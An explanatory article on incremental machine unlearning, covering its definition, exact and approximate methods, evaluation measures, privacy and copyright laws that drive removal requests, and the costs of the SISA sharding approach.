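# Incremental unlearning: removing data or knowledge from a trained model as requests arrive

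## What incremental unlearning is and how it differs from removing data once

Incremental unlearning removes data or knowledge from a trained machine-learning model over a series of requests. Each removal starts from the model the previous one produced, without retraining from scratch in between. A request may cover a single record, everything one person contributed, a whole category such as one face in a face-recognition system, or a body of knowledge such as what a language model can state about a particular author. Other names for it are continual, sequential, iterative or online unlearning. It is a branch of machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model.

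Deleting a record from a database does not remove it from a model trained on it. Training adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, until the model's outputs fit the training data. Each record changes the weights slightly, and that effect remains after the record is deleted. An engineer can't simply find and clear a record in the weights, because they don't store each record in its own labelled place. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) points to attacks that can reveal whether a given record was in the training data, and to others that extract private information from the model.

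In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), the computer scientists Cao and Yang describe a member of their laboratory who lent his laptop to a friend. The friend searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and news about the show kept arriving on the owner's phone even after he had deleted the search from his history. They also cite an attack on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing and recommendation site, that used the site's recommendations to infer six purchases per user with 90% accuracy for more than a million users. People have many reasons to want such traces removed, and privacy law gives some of their requests legal force.

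### The retraining standard

The usual standard for judging a removal, called the retraining standard, is the model you would get by training from scratch on the remaining data. Retraining is also the most obvious way to carry out a removal, and its only serious drawback is the amount of computation it takes.

Training involves chance because the weights start at random values and the data arrive in random order. Two runs on identical data therefore give different models, so no single retrained model is the correct one. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) defines removal as exact when the updated model's outputs have the same distribution as those of a retrained model. Any other removal is approximate. Researchers call an approximate method certified if it has a proven bound on the difference from retraining.

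A model that meets this standard may still classify a deleted record correctly. In *Challenging Forgets* (2024), a classifier retrained without randomly chosen records misclassifies only about 5.8% of them, because they resemble the records that stayed. An unlearning method that made the model misclassify all of them would go too far, and the unusual errors might reveal which records had been in the training data. When a whole class is deleted, however, the model's accuracy on that class should be zero, because a classifier that never saw the class in training would not have learned to predict it.

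### One removal and a series of removals

One-time unlearning removes a fixed forget set F from a model trained on a dataset D. The method takes the model and F, often with some of the remaining data, and returns a new model. The process ends after the developer compares the new model with one retrained on D without F.

In the incremental case the original model M₀ is only the starting point. A first request names a forget set F₁, and the method produces M₁. A second request names F₂, and the method produces M₂ from M₁, not from M₀. At step t the method starts from Mₜ₋₁ and has three obligations:

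- remove the new forget set Fₜ;
- keep F₁ to Fₜ₋₁, the previously forgotten set, removed;
- preserve performance on the retain set, which is D without any of the sets F₁ to Fₜ.

Feng, Tu and colleagues (2026) include this series in their definition of the problem in *FG-OrIU*, a method that edits the features inside image models. In one experiment, they start with a network that recognises 100 people and remove 20 of them at each of four requests. The retain set shrinks from 80 people to 60, then 40, then 20, so some of the people the network must still recognise after one request are removed at the next. They also report accuracy on the people removed at earlier steps, which doesn't apply when there is only one removal.

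Keeping old deletions in effect is difficult because the operator is not supposed to have the deleted data any more. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026), a paper on image generators, assumes that the operator discards each raw item once its request is complete. By the tenth request, the operator can no longer use the first nine items in training, but the resulting model should still behave like one retrained without any of the ten.

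The change of starting point also undermines guarantees. A guarantee for a single removal assumes that the starting model came from ordinary training, but after the first request the starting model is the output of an earlier removal. If that removal was exact, the guarantee is barely weakened, because the output is statistically the same as a freshly trained model (provided that the choice of the next request does not depend on what the model has revealed). If it was approximate, the next correction starts from a model that is already slightly off, and a guarantee for the series requires showing that the errors stay small. Mercuri and colleagues note that their definitions mostly describe a one-time batch, and they write out the series as a separate case. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) likewise distinguishes its problem from earlier work, which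 removed a single batch from the original fitted model.

Incremental unlearning also needs a more carefully defined standard of comparison. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) points out that each released model results from a history of learning and unlearning, so it is unclear which reference model it should match. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) holds that when every version is public, the whole sequence of releases, not just the latest model, must be hard to distinguish from a sequence of retrained models.

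The definition does not depend on how much each step removes. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on language models, collects requests and handles them in periodic rounds, each of which may cover several topics. This is still incremental unlearning, because each round starts from the system the previous one left. The paper adds the useful condition that the final behaviour should not depend on the order of the requests.

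### Neighbouring uses of the word

Unlearning is incremental when a model handles removal requests one after another. The term does not refer to the many small weight adjustments a method typically makes to carry out one request, since nearly all unlearning is gradual in that sense. In *DISCERN*, Segura-Kunsagi, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues (2026) remove 20 image classes one at a time, with up to 30 passes over the data for each request. This is incremental unlearning in 20 steps, however many adjustments each step takes. They also remove the same 20 classes together, again in up to 30 passes, which is one-time unlearning. During a single removal, the whole forget set stays available, so a later adjustment can repair an earlier one. With each new request, the forget set changes, and the previous one is usually no longer available.

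Incremental unlearning shares techniques with incremental learning, but they are different tasks. In incremental learning, new data keep arriving, and the difficulty is to learn from them without losing what the model learned before. In incremental unlearning, the model must forget what it learned from some of the data while retaining what it learned from the rest. Some systems do both. In *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026), each time step has a learning stage, in which the model trains on a new task, followed by an unlearning stage, in which it may have to forget earlier tasks. Feng and colleagues study only removals.

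The literature is not consistent about any of this. Qureshi, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Incremental Unlearning*, a survey of the subject, use the term for any method by which a model can progressively forget data or knowledge without retraining from scratch. Their formula looks for weights that minimise

error on the remaining data + γ × penalty for keeping the removed data,

where γ sets how much the removal counts. It contains one forget set and no term for earlier requests. One could apply it again and again, but nothing in the second application would hold the first deletion in place. The survey also counts methods that take out one fixed set by many small changes to the weights, such as repeatedly pruning parts of a language model to weaken an unwanted ability. The narrower meaning, with the series of requests in the definition, is the more useful one, because the return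 of deleted material and the build-up of errors across requests only come into view when there is a series.

### A model that can forget exactly

For some simple models, making many removals is no different from making one. Suppose we fit a straight line through the origin, y = bx, to the three points (1, 2), (2, 5) and (3, 9). The least-squares slope b is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x². If we store those two sums with the model, we can remove a point by subtracting its xy and x² from them and dividing again.

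| State of the model | Sum of xy | Sum of x² | Slope b |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three points | 39 | 14 | 2.79 |
| After removing (3, 9) | 12 | 5 | 2.4 |
| After also removing (1, 2) | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |

Refitting the line to the one remaining point, (2, 5), also gives a slope of 5/2 = 2.5. Removing both points at once or in the opposite order gives the same slope. No error builds up, however many removals there are, and neither the slope nor the sums depend on the deleted points.

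Cao and Yang, who coined the term "machine unlearning", built their general method on this idea. They rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depends on a small number of sums rather than directly on individual records. Linear regression can be written this way, as can naive Bayes, a classifier that works from counts of how often each feature occurs with each label. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript that uses such counts, retraining to remove one polluted sample took more than a day, while updating the counts took less than a second.

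Exact removal is older than the term "incremental unlearning". In *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (2000), Cauwenberghs and Poggio worked on support vector machines, which separate two classes by a boundary that depends only on some of the training points. Their algorithm adds one point at a time and adjusts the solution so that it stays optimal for every point seen so far. It can also run in reverse to remove a point, which they called "decremental unlearning". They wanted to estimate how well a classifier would do on new data, not to protect privacy. To do this, they took out each training point in turn and checked whether the classifier without it would still get that point right. Each check started again from the full solution, so the paper did not consider a series of removals that build on one another, although the algorithm could be used for one.

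Neural networks have no such totals. For the straight line, the two stored totals are enough to work out how any value of b should change to reduce the error. In a network, a record's effect on the next adjustment depends on all the current weights, through many layers of non-linear functions, and no short list of totals covers every setting the weights might take. Storing the totals from each training step and subtracting the deleted record's share would not help either. The record altered the weights at the first step that used it, so the later contributions of all the other records were calculated using weights it had affected. Cao and Yang observe that in gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, a change in one iteration can alter all the following ones.

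For such step-by-step algorithms, they proposed starting from the old solution, removing the record and continuing training until it converges again. For a detector of malicious PDF files, this cut the average number of iterations from 42 to 2.4. The method is exact when the algorithm can converge to only one answer, as a support vector machine does. It can also be exact when a fresh run might have started from the old solution. Neither condition holds for a neural network, because it can converge to many different answers and its fresh runs start from random weights rather than weights shaped partly by the deleted data.

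### Three measures that pull against each other

Cao and Yang judged a removal by its completeness and its speed. They measured completeness as the share of test inputs on which the unlearned model and a retrained one give the same prediction, so a wrong prediction didn't lower the score if the retrained model made it too. Most later work splits completeness into forgetting quality and retained accuracy, and also measures the time or computing power each request takes. Forgetting quality is how completely the target has been removed, according to a stated test. Retained accuracy, which papers on language models call utility, is how well the model still performs on what it should keep.

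The reason to use any method other than retraining is to save computing time. The approximate methods that Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues timed took 46 to 910 seconds to remove one class, while retraining took 5,504 seconds. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 2.5 to 14.2 minutes for approximate methods and 70.1 minutes for retraining. The difference adds up over a series of requests. At the speeds Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues measured, 20 separate retrainings would take more than 30 hours, while 20 runs of the fastest method would take about 15 minutes.

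Removing knowledge without full retraining can damage what the model should keep, because the same weights serve both. When Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues tested removing one class from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of pictures in 100 classes, a method called LF-SSD cut one network's accuracy on that class to zero, but its accuracy on the other 99 classes fell from 85% to 1%. Another method, Boundary Expand, kept a different network's accuracy on the other classes at 85%, but that network still recognised the class it was meant to forget 77% of the time. Retraining avoids this problem only if it runs for long enough. Feng and colleagues retrained a face-recognition network from random weights for no more passes than the other methods had, and it recognised fewer than 10% of the pictures of the people it was meant to keep, compared with 74% for the original network. *Null Space Constrained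 Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) argues that serial requests make it even harder to forget some things while keeping others, because each new removal may interfere with earlier ones.

To compare methods that strike the balance differently, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues combine the two accuracy figures into one score, H. Let Aᵣ be accuracy on the retained classes and A_f accuracy on all the classes forgotten so far. H is the harmonic mean of Aᵣ and 1 − A_f:

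H = 2 × Aᵣ × (1 − A_f) / (Aᵣ + 1 − A_f)

After 20 successive removals, the paper's own method left one network with an accuracy of 0.78 on the retained classes and 0.18 on the forgotten classes, which gives an H of about 0.80. Retraining scores about 0.93 on the same task. H suits this purpose because a harmonic mean stays low when either of its parts is low. For example, a model with 85% accuracy on all classes before any unlearning has an H of about 0.25, whereas an ordinary average of 0.85 and 0.15 would give it 0.5.

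H does not account for the resources that unlearning uses, and it makes sense only for forgetting whole classes, where the right target accuracy is zero. It also measures only the model's answers, so information could remain in the inner layers without lowering the score. H is not comparable with the "H-Mean" that Feng and colleagues report, which replaces 1 − A_f with the drop in accuracy on the forgotten classes. That drop cannot exceed the model's initial accuracy on those classes. After the first request, their method has 74.25% accuracy on the retained faces and zero on the forgotten ones. Its H-Mean is about 74%, whereas H would be 85%.

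## When removal requests keep arriving: privacy law, copyright, stale data and bad data

Removal requests can arrive at any time after a model is trained. Someone may want their personal data erased, or an author may object to a chatbot reproducing their book. Developers may also want to remove training data that they discover were mislabelled, planted by an attacker or out of date. These cases differ in how quickly the operator must act and in whether the model itself has to change.

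| Reason | Who asks | How requests arrive | Time allowed | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law | The person concerned | One at a time | One month, or three in complex cases | Stored data, and the model if it contains personal data and the change is proportionate |
| California's Delete Act | Residents, through a state website | In batches, at least every 45 days | Up to 90 days | Data brokers' records |
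| Copyright | Authors and publishers | As disputes arise | Set by a court or settlement | What the model outputs |
| Bad data | The developer | As checks uncover it | The developer's choice | The model's behaviour |
| Stale data | The developer | Steadily, or when a fact changes | The developer's choice | The model's predictions or answers |

### Requests under European privacy law

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The duty to erase falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators that enforce the law. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds for a request, including that the controller no longer needs the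 data or that it used them unlawfully. The right also has five exceptions, including ones for freedom of expression and for research that erasure would seriously impair.

Withdrawn consent is another of the six grounds, if the controller has no other legal basis for using the data. People can withdraw consent at any time, so a hospital that trained a model on volunteers' scans might hear from one volunteer in March and another in June. The French privacy regulator, CNIL, accepts in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that an organisation need not keep identifying details just so that people can withdraw later. The organisation must have told people this before they consented, for example by warning them that it would not be able to erase their data from the model.

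A controller has one month from receiving a request to tell the person what it has done. It may take two more months if the number or complexity of requests makes this necessary. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long will it take?* adds that a refusal, with reasons, is also due within one month. Each request has its own deadline, so a controller that batches requests must meet the deadline of the oldest one in the batch.

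The EDPB's report covers a 2025 survey by 32 authorities, to which 764 controllers replied. Most had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. Controllers tended to refuse either very few requests or more than half. The authorities that carried out enforcement checks found the refusals justified overall.

These numbers are weak evidence of how many requests the developer of a popular chatbot would receive, because more than half of the respondents were public bodies, many of them local authorities, and only about a tenth of the organisations that the regulators contacted replied. The report also found that customers were more likely to request erasure than employees or people dealing with public services. Still, many organisations that train a small model on their own records will probably receive so few requests that they could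 retrain after each one.

### Whether the law reaches the model

Erasing a record from a training dataset is much like erasing it from any other large database. Whether the controller must also change the model depends on whether the model contains personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) holds that a model can contain personal data, even though its weights are only numbers, because someone may be able to recover information about a person from them.

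Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody could extract the personal data of any person it was trained on directly from the model, or obtain that data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. Regulators judge this case by case, considering all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They take into account cost, time, current technology and who has access to the model. A public model may need to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only employees can use. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice cannot be anonymous. CNIL considers that large language models generally aren't anonymous either, since they can provide information about real people, especially public figures.

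A supposedly anonymous model could come back under privacy law if someone develops a better extraction attack. Each removal also produces a new model, and test results from the old one may not hold for it. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on erasure across machine-learning supply chains, argues that a controller must examine the model itself and not just its training data. One model may memorise a record that another trained on the same data does not, and a model can also infer or invent details that were never in the data.

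Under EDPB guidance, if a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, regulators may order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model. They may also consider how the developer could fix the problem, such as by retraining. A developer that can convincingly remove the data can therefore argue against having to erase the whole model. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation.

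The opinion also mentions unlearning as a possible safeguard. A developer might invite people to report personal data that the model reproduces, and how to reproduce it, then try unlearning techniques on those cases. The opinion suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that data from people who object during that period is left out of training and doesn't have to be removed from the model later.

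### What counts as an adequate response

Before a controller can remove someone's data from a model, it has to find out what the model has learned about them. CNIL acknowledges that this is not generally possible today unless the person supplies more information. The developer of a language model may ask the person for the prompts that seem to reveal their data, and CNIL recommends that developers also run their own test prompts. Even a correct answer about someone doesn't prove that the model memorised it, because the answer may have come from patterns in other data or from a web search by the chatbot.

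A controller that can show it cannot identify the person in the model may say so in its response. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this rule would create a loophole, since almost any developer of a large model could claim that it cannot find a given person.

Once the controller has found the data, its obligations depend on proportionality. CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could cause against the cost and feasibility of removing them. In one of its examples, a public figure asks to have their data erased from a language model that correctly describes public figures' roles using many public sources. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In another example, an insurer's model reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim in answer to certain questions. The controller must in principle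 offer a solution, even though the customer hadn't objected to being in the training data.

CNIL describes retraining as the most effective solution and allows controllers to do it periodically, so that one run handles several requests. The schedule must still meet the legal deadline. Suppose a developer completes a six-week training run at the end of each quarter. A request that arrives on 1 March, after the current run has begun, must wait until the end of June. That is four months, one month longer than the law allows at most. When a request would have to wait too long, CNIL suggests filtering the system's outputs until the next retraining.

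A filter blocks or masks certain answers without changing the model's weights. CNIL prefers using general rules to detect personal data over keeping a list of people who have objected, because the list may change the outputs in ways that reveal who is on it. The controller must also show that users cannot bypass the filter. Grasshoff and colleagues doubt that filters can be more than an emergency measure, since the data remain in the model and attackers have already bypassed such protections.

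Lawyers disagree about whether a person can insist on full retraining. Grasshoff and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Juliussen, Rui and Johansen, which argues that Article 17 supports such a demand because only full retraining has a proven guarantee. That premise is too strong, because some simple models allow exact removal without retraining and certified methods come with proofs. The argument is stronger for large neural networks, but CNIL says cost can justify refusal. CNIL's view carries weight in France, where it enforces the law, but it isn't a court ruling. CNIL also warns that if unlearning techniques improve, developers may later have to grant requests they can refuse today.

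When requests arrive one after another, a controller might satisfy ten people with little loss of accuracy and then find that removing the eleventh person's data makes the model much worse. Grasshoff and colleagues consider it unclear how far such damage can justify refusing a request. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds to the problem by requiring high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy. It would seem unfair to refuse the eleventh person because of damage caused by the first ten removals, but the controller may have no good alternative short of retraining.

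### Copies and derived models

A developer often passes its model to other organisations, which adapt it and pass it on again. Grasshoff and colleagues call the resulting versions "models in the dark", because the original developer and the people in the training data often don't know they exist. If the original model contained someone's data, these versions may contain it too, and removing the data from the original doesn't remove it from them.

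The controller's duties depend on how it distributed the model:

- If it keeps the model on its own servers and offers access as a service, it needs to update only that copy.
- If it gave the model to particular organisations, it must tell them about the erasure unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. CNIL also expects it to supply an updated version and, if necessary, use contracts to require recipients to switch.
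- If it published the model, it must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers who are using the data. This is nearly impossible for a model such as Meta's Llama, which has had more than a billion downloads.

Each removal creates another version of the model. After the fifth removal, one customer might be using the latest version while another still uses an adapted copy of version two. Sending that customer new weights would not be enough, because it would still have to repeat its adaptation on them or remove the data from its own copy. The weight files also run to many gigabytes, and Grasshoff and colleagues know of no established method for making such updates smaller.

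The same problem can arise inside one company when a model keeps learning from new data, because each version depends on all the earlier ones. A request concerning one version therefore affects every later version, and the developer may have to make a series of removals.

### California's deletion platform

California has made it much easier to send deletion requests in large numbers. Its Delete Act covers data brokers, businesses that collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) runs a website where a resident can send one request to all of them. CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP)* reports more than 600 registered brokers.

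Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to retrieve new requests at least once every 45 days. According to TechInformed, they then have 45 days from each download to report what they have done, so the whole process can take up to 90 days. ABC7 Los Angeles' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026) reports that after the first deletion, brokers must keep deleting newly collected data about the person every 45 days, and that the law does not cap fines.

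Use of the platform has grown quickly. The California Department of Technology's *California gives residents new control over who profits from their personal data* (2026) counted more than 155,000 requests in January 2026, and CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reported more than 300,000 sign-ups by 2 June. Smalley's *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026) reported more than 600,000 users by late November, with an average of more than 200 deletions each. If that average covers all users, brokers have carried out more than 120 million deletions, or roughly 200,000 per broker. Most of the European controllers in the EDPB survey received fewer than ten requests a year. The main reason for the difference is probably that a Californian fills in one form, while a European has to approach each organisation separately.

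These deletions apply to brokers' records, however, and CalPrivacy's description of the platform does not extend them to trained models. A broker that has trained a model on the records may also have to consider the state's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Assembly Bill 1008, passed in 2024, amended the CCPA to cover personal information in AI systems that can output it. This appears to make some models subject to deletion requests, but the amendment does not specify whether a business should retrain the model, edit it or filter its answers.

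The CCPA applies to many businesses besides brokers. The usual time limit for CCPA deletion requests is 45 days, according to HeySoCal's *One request to delete your data from every registered data broker*. Businesses have not had to delete information they obtained from third parties, but a law signed on 27 September 2026 removes this exemption from 1 January 2027, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

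The new law also allows businesses to keep a suppression list, which is a record of people whose information they must not add again. Without one, a business could delete someone's details and later buy them again. The same approach would help a model developer keep deleted people's data out of the next training run, but the developer would have to keep some information about each person who asked to be deleted.

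### Copyright claims

Authors and publishers may also want a developer to remove their work, and their claims arrive separately as they discover what a model can reproduce. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, distinguish training on a protected work from producing text that closely resembles it. They suggest a court could order a developer to remove the work. Retraining a large language model without one book would cost far too much, so the court might accept a less drastic remedy. Copyright law has no general equivalent of the GDPR's one-month limit, so the court's order or a settlement would set the timetable.

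To study a series of such claims, Dou and colleagues took two language models trained on ten books and removed one book at a time. The books came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright texts, and stood in for protected works. After each removal, they gave the model the first half of a short passage and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. They ran this test on the newly removed book, the books removed earlier and 100 other books that the model was supposed to retain.

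This test measures what the model writes, so a model could pass it while still knowing the plot of *Pride and Prejudice*. That may be acceptable, because copyright protects an author's expression and not the facts or ideas in a book. An output filter might therefore be enough in principle, but Dou and colleagues found that neither a filter blocking word sequences from the books nor an instruction not to reproduce protected text did enough to prevent the model from producing text close to the original. A filter that looks for exact matches can miss a passage with a few words changed.

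### Bad data found in stages

Bad training data include examples with the wrong label and "poisoned" examples, which an attacker planted to make the model misbehave. A developer rarely finds them all at once. A user complaint may lead the developer to one faulty batch, and a later check may show that the same supplier provided several others.

The retraining standard can be the wrong goal here. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 pictures of stop signs to a dataset, each with a small yellow sticker and the label "speed limit", and the developer finds only 200 of them. A model retrained without those 200 would still learn from the other 800, and would probably still misread a stop sign with a sticker on it. An unlearning method that matched the retrained model perfectly would have the same fault. The developer wants a model that reads the signs correctly, so the useful measures are how often the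 sticker still causes a misreading and how accurate the model is on ordinary pictures.

Qureshi and colleagues call this corrective unlearning and describe it as particularly useful when only part of the bad data is known. One method they discuss, Selective Synaptic Dampening, estimates which weights the known bad examples affected most and weakens those weights. This should also reduce the effect of undiscovered bad examples if the model uses the same weights for them, but it may weaken what the model learned from ordinary examples too.

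A series of repairs is easier to manage than a series of privacy requests in two respects. The developer usually has no duty to destroy the bad examples, so it can keep the first 200 pictures to check every later version of the model, and it can reuse mislabelled examples after correcting the labels. There is also no outside deadline, so the developer can make a quick repair when it finds the first batch, keep looking, and retrain once it is reasonably confident that it has found the rest.

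### Stale data

Qureshi and colleagues also recommend incremental unlearning for keeping models up to date, since a model that fits old data too closely can make poor decisions when conditions change. Overfitting and outdated data are different problems, and removing data is not always the best solution to either.

One reason to remove data is that the process being predicted, such as electricity demand or house prices, has changed, and old observations make predictions worse. A common remedy is a sliding window, in which the model uses only the most recent observations and each new one replaces the oldest. Updating the straight line fitted to three points in the previous section takes one addition and one subtraction for each stored sum. If (4, 10) arrives and (1, 2) drops out, the sums of xy and x² become 39 + 40 − 2 = 77 and 14 + 16 − 1 = 29, and the slope changes from 2.79 to 2.66.

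A developer can also gradually reduce the weight of old observations. If each step multiplies that weight by 0.9, an observation has about 12% of its original weight after 20 steps. This would not satisfy someone who wanted their record erased, but it may be enough for forecasting. Continuing to train a neural network on recent data has a similar, though less predictable, effect.

Unlearning is worth the extra trouble only if the old data still distort predictions after the model is updated on recent data. To test this, a developer could update one copy of the model, remove the old data from another copy before giving it the same update, and compare their forecasts. In practice, unlearning can be hard to distinguish from ordinary updating. For example, Qureshi and colleagues describe a method for systems that learn by trial and error in which the system collects fresh experience and trains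 on it, so that older experience gradually matters less.

The other problem is outdated facts, such as a language model naming a minister who has since left office. If the developer removes that fact, the model has no replacement and may guess. It needs the new minister's name, and it should probably keep the old one, because someone may ask who held the post in 2024. Dou and colleagues distinguish unlearning from model editing, which corrects a model's answers without trying to erase the underlying information. Editing suits most outdated facts better than unlearning does.

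Privacy law sometimes requires a correction too. Under Article 16 of the GDPR, people can ask a controller to correct inaccurate data about them. CNIL mentions the case of a model that presents a living person as dead. Grasshoff and colleagues note that a developer can unlearn the false information and then train the model on the correct version.

### When incremental unlearning is not needed

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply to it, and the controller has to deal only with the stored data. CNIL encourages developers to anonymise the training data or, failing that, to make sure the finished model is anonymous. This isn't always practical, and the developer in CNIL's insurance example had not made the model anonymous because doing so would have reduced its performance. The EDPB's report on erasure also found that some controllers were using ineffective anonymisation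 instead of deleting data. An anonymous model may still need changes for other reasons, such as poisoned data.

There is also little reason to use incremental unlearning when retraining is quick. A model that predicts late payments from a few thousand spreadsheet rows may take only seconds to train, so its owner can delete the rows and retrain after every request. For larger models, the choice depends on whether repeated removals take less time and computing than scheduled retraining. Retraining a model of any size is possible only if the owner still has the rest of the training data, and CNIL does not require controllers to keep data just so they can retrain.

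Developers can also keep the information outside the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model along with the user's question. To remove a document, the operator deletes it from the collection and the search index. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so damage doesn't build up over repeated deletions, and their order doesn't matter.

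This works only for information that the model didn't also learn in training. If a company deletes a customer's file from its document collection but had trained the model on the same file, the model may still answer questions about that customer. CNIL points out that when a third party has added the document collection, people must send their requests to that party, not to the system's supplier.

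## Retraining only the part of the model that saw the data

Some researchers avoid retraining the whole model by arranging the original training so that each record affects only a small part of it. When a removal request arrives, the developer retrains only that part.

The best argument for this approach is that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it has forgotten a record. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi, Jia and colleagues point out that training on different data can produce almost the same weights. A developer could therefore do nothing and claim that the model was trained on a dataset without the deleted record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that whether a model has forgotten a record depends on how the developer made it, not on its weights.

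This counts against judging an approximate method by how close its weights are to those of a retrained model, but it doesn't rule out an approximate method whose procedure comes with a proof. The objection also applies to retraining itself, since an auditor would have to check the training process to confirm that the developer left the record out.

### How SISA works

The best-known method of this kind is SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Machine Unlearning*. A company with 100,000 customer records could use it as follows:

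1. Split the records at random into separate groups called shards, for example 20 shards of 5,000 records. Each record goes into only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training, so a record can affect only one of them.
3. Within each shard, add the data in stages called slices. Train on slice 1 and save the weights, then continue training on slices 1 and 2 and save them again, and so on.
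4. To make a prediction, give the input to all 20 models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.

Suppose a customer whose record is in slice 3 of shard 7 asks the company to remove it. The company deletes the record, loads the weights it saved for shard 7 after training on slice 2, and retrains from slice 3 onwards. It also replaces the later saved weights, because the record influenced them. The other 19 models stay as they are.

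The method for combining answers should not depend on the training data either. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training an extra model to weight each answer, but the gain in accuracy was modest, and the extra model would need retraining if someone deleted a record used to train it.

SISA's removals are exact relative to a fresh SISA run on the remaining data, not to one large model trained on all the remaining data. As with other exact methods, errors do not build up over a series of requests, as long as people don't choose what to delete after seeing the published models.

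Slicing makes a typical removal at most 1.5 times faster if every stage uses the same number of passes. With four slices, the stages take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of work. Removing data from slice 4 means repeating 40% of the shard's training, while removing data from slice 1 means repeating all of it. The average over the four slices is 75%, and it approaches two thirds as the number of slices grows.

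It also takes storage. With 20 shards and 50 slices, the company would have to keep 1,000 sets of weights. It works only for algorithms that can continue training from a saved state. That excludes decision trees, because new data can change the tree's first split.

### What a series of requests costs

Without slicing, a single request to a system with 20 shards requires retraining one shard's model, on 5% of the data. For several requests, the amount of retraining depends on whether the developer handles them separately or together. The table shows the expected amount as a share of one full training run, ignoring the slight shrinking of the shards as data is removed.

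| Number of requests | Handled one at a time | Handled together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 40% | 34% |
| 20 | 100% | 64% |
| 60 | 300% | 95% |

Handling requests together saves work when two of them fall in the same shard. With 20 shards and eight requests spread at random, the chance that a given shard contains none of the requested data is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The developer can expect to retrain about 34% of the shards. In general, K requests spread at random over S shards require retraining about 1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ of the shards.

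With 60 requests, only about one of the 20 shards doesn't need retraining, so the developer might as well retrain everything. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that SISA saves time only if there are fewer than about three requests per shard.

That limit assumes that the developer can wait and handle all the requests at once. If each request needs an immediate response, 60 requests require the equivalent of three full training runs with SISA and 60 without it. SISA is therefore most useful to a developer who cannot wait for requests to accumulate.

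Bourtoule and colleagues argue that real request rates, at around one per million records, are low enough. But the limit depends on the number of requests, not their share of the data. At that rate, a dataset of a billion records would produce 1,000 requests, and the developer would need more than 330 shards to stay within the limit. Each shard would still have plenty of data, but every prediction would require running more than 330 models.

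A developer who knows which people are likely to request deletion can put them in the same few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company operating in three countries with different request rates. Grouping customers this way reduced expected retraining, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards. They also warn that such grouping could make predictions less fair, because people whom a model treats badly may be more likely to ask for deletion.

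### Why more shards make the models weaker

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices per shard. They compared it with retraining one model from scratch after the same batch of requests. The third column of the table contains values from the formula above, and the last two contain their results.

| Dataset | Requests | Expected speed-up from shards alone | Reported speed-up with slices | Loss of accuracy |
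|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 3.0 times | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 18 | 1.7 times | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.2 times | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The speed-up is smallest on ImageNet mainly because that test had the most requests, not because the task is harder. Task difficulty affects accuracy much more than it affects the speed-up. The ImageNet accuracy figure is top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses.

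ImageNet has about 1,280 pictures per class, so a model trained on one of 20 shards sees only about 64 of each. SVHN has only ten classes, with about 3,000 pictures of each in every shard. A large network with 64 examples of a class tends to learn the details of those pictures instead of what the class has in common. Combining 20 such models cancels out some of their errors, but none of them has learned from the full variety of examples. Averaging the models' confidence in each label, instead of counting votes, recovered about four points of top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Even on the simpler tasks, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over five points.

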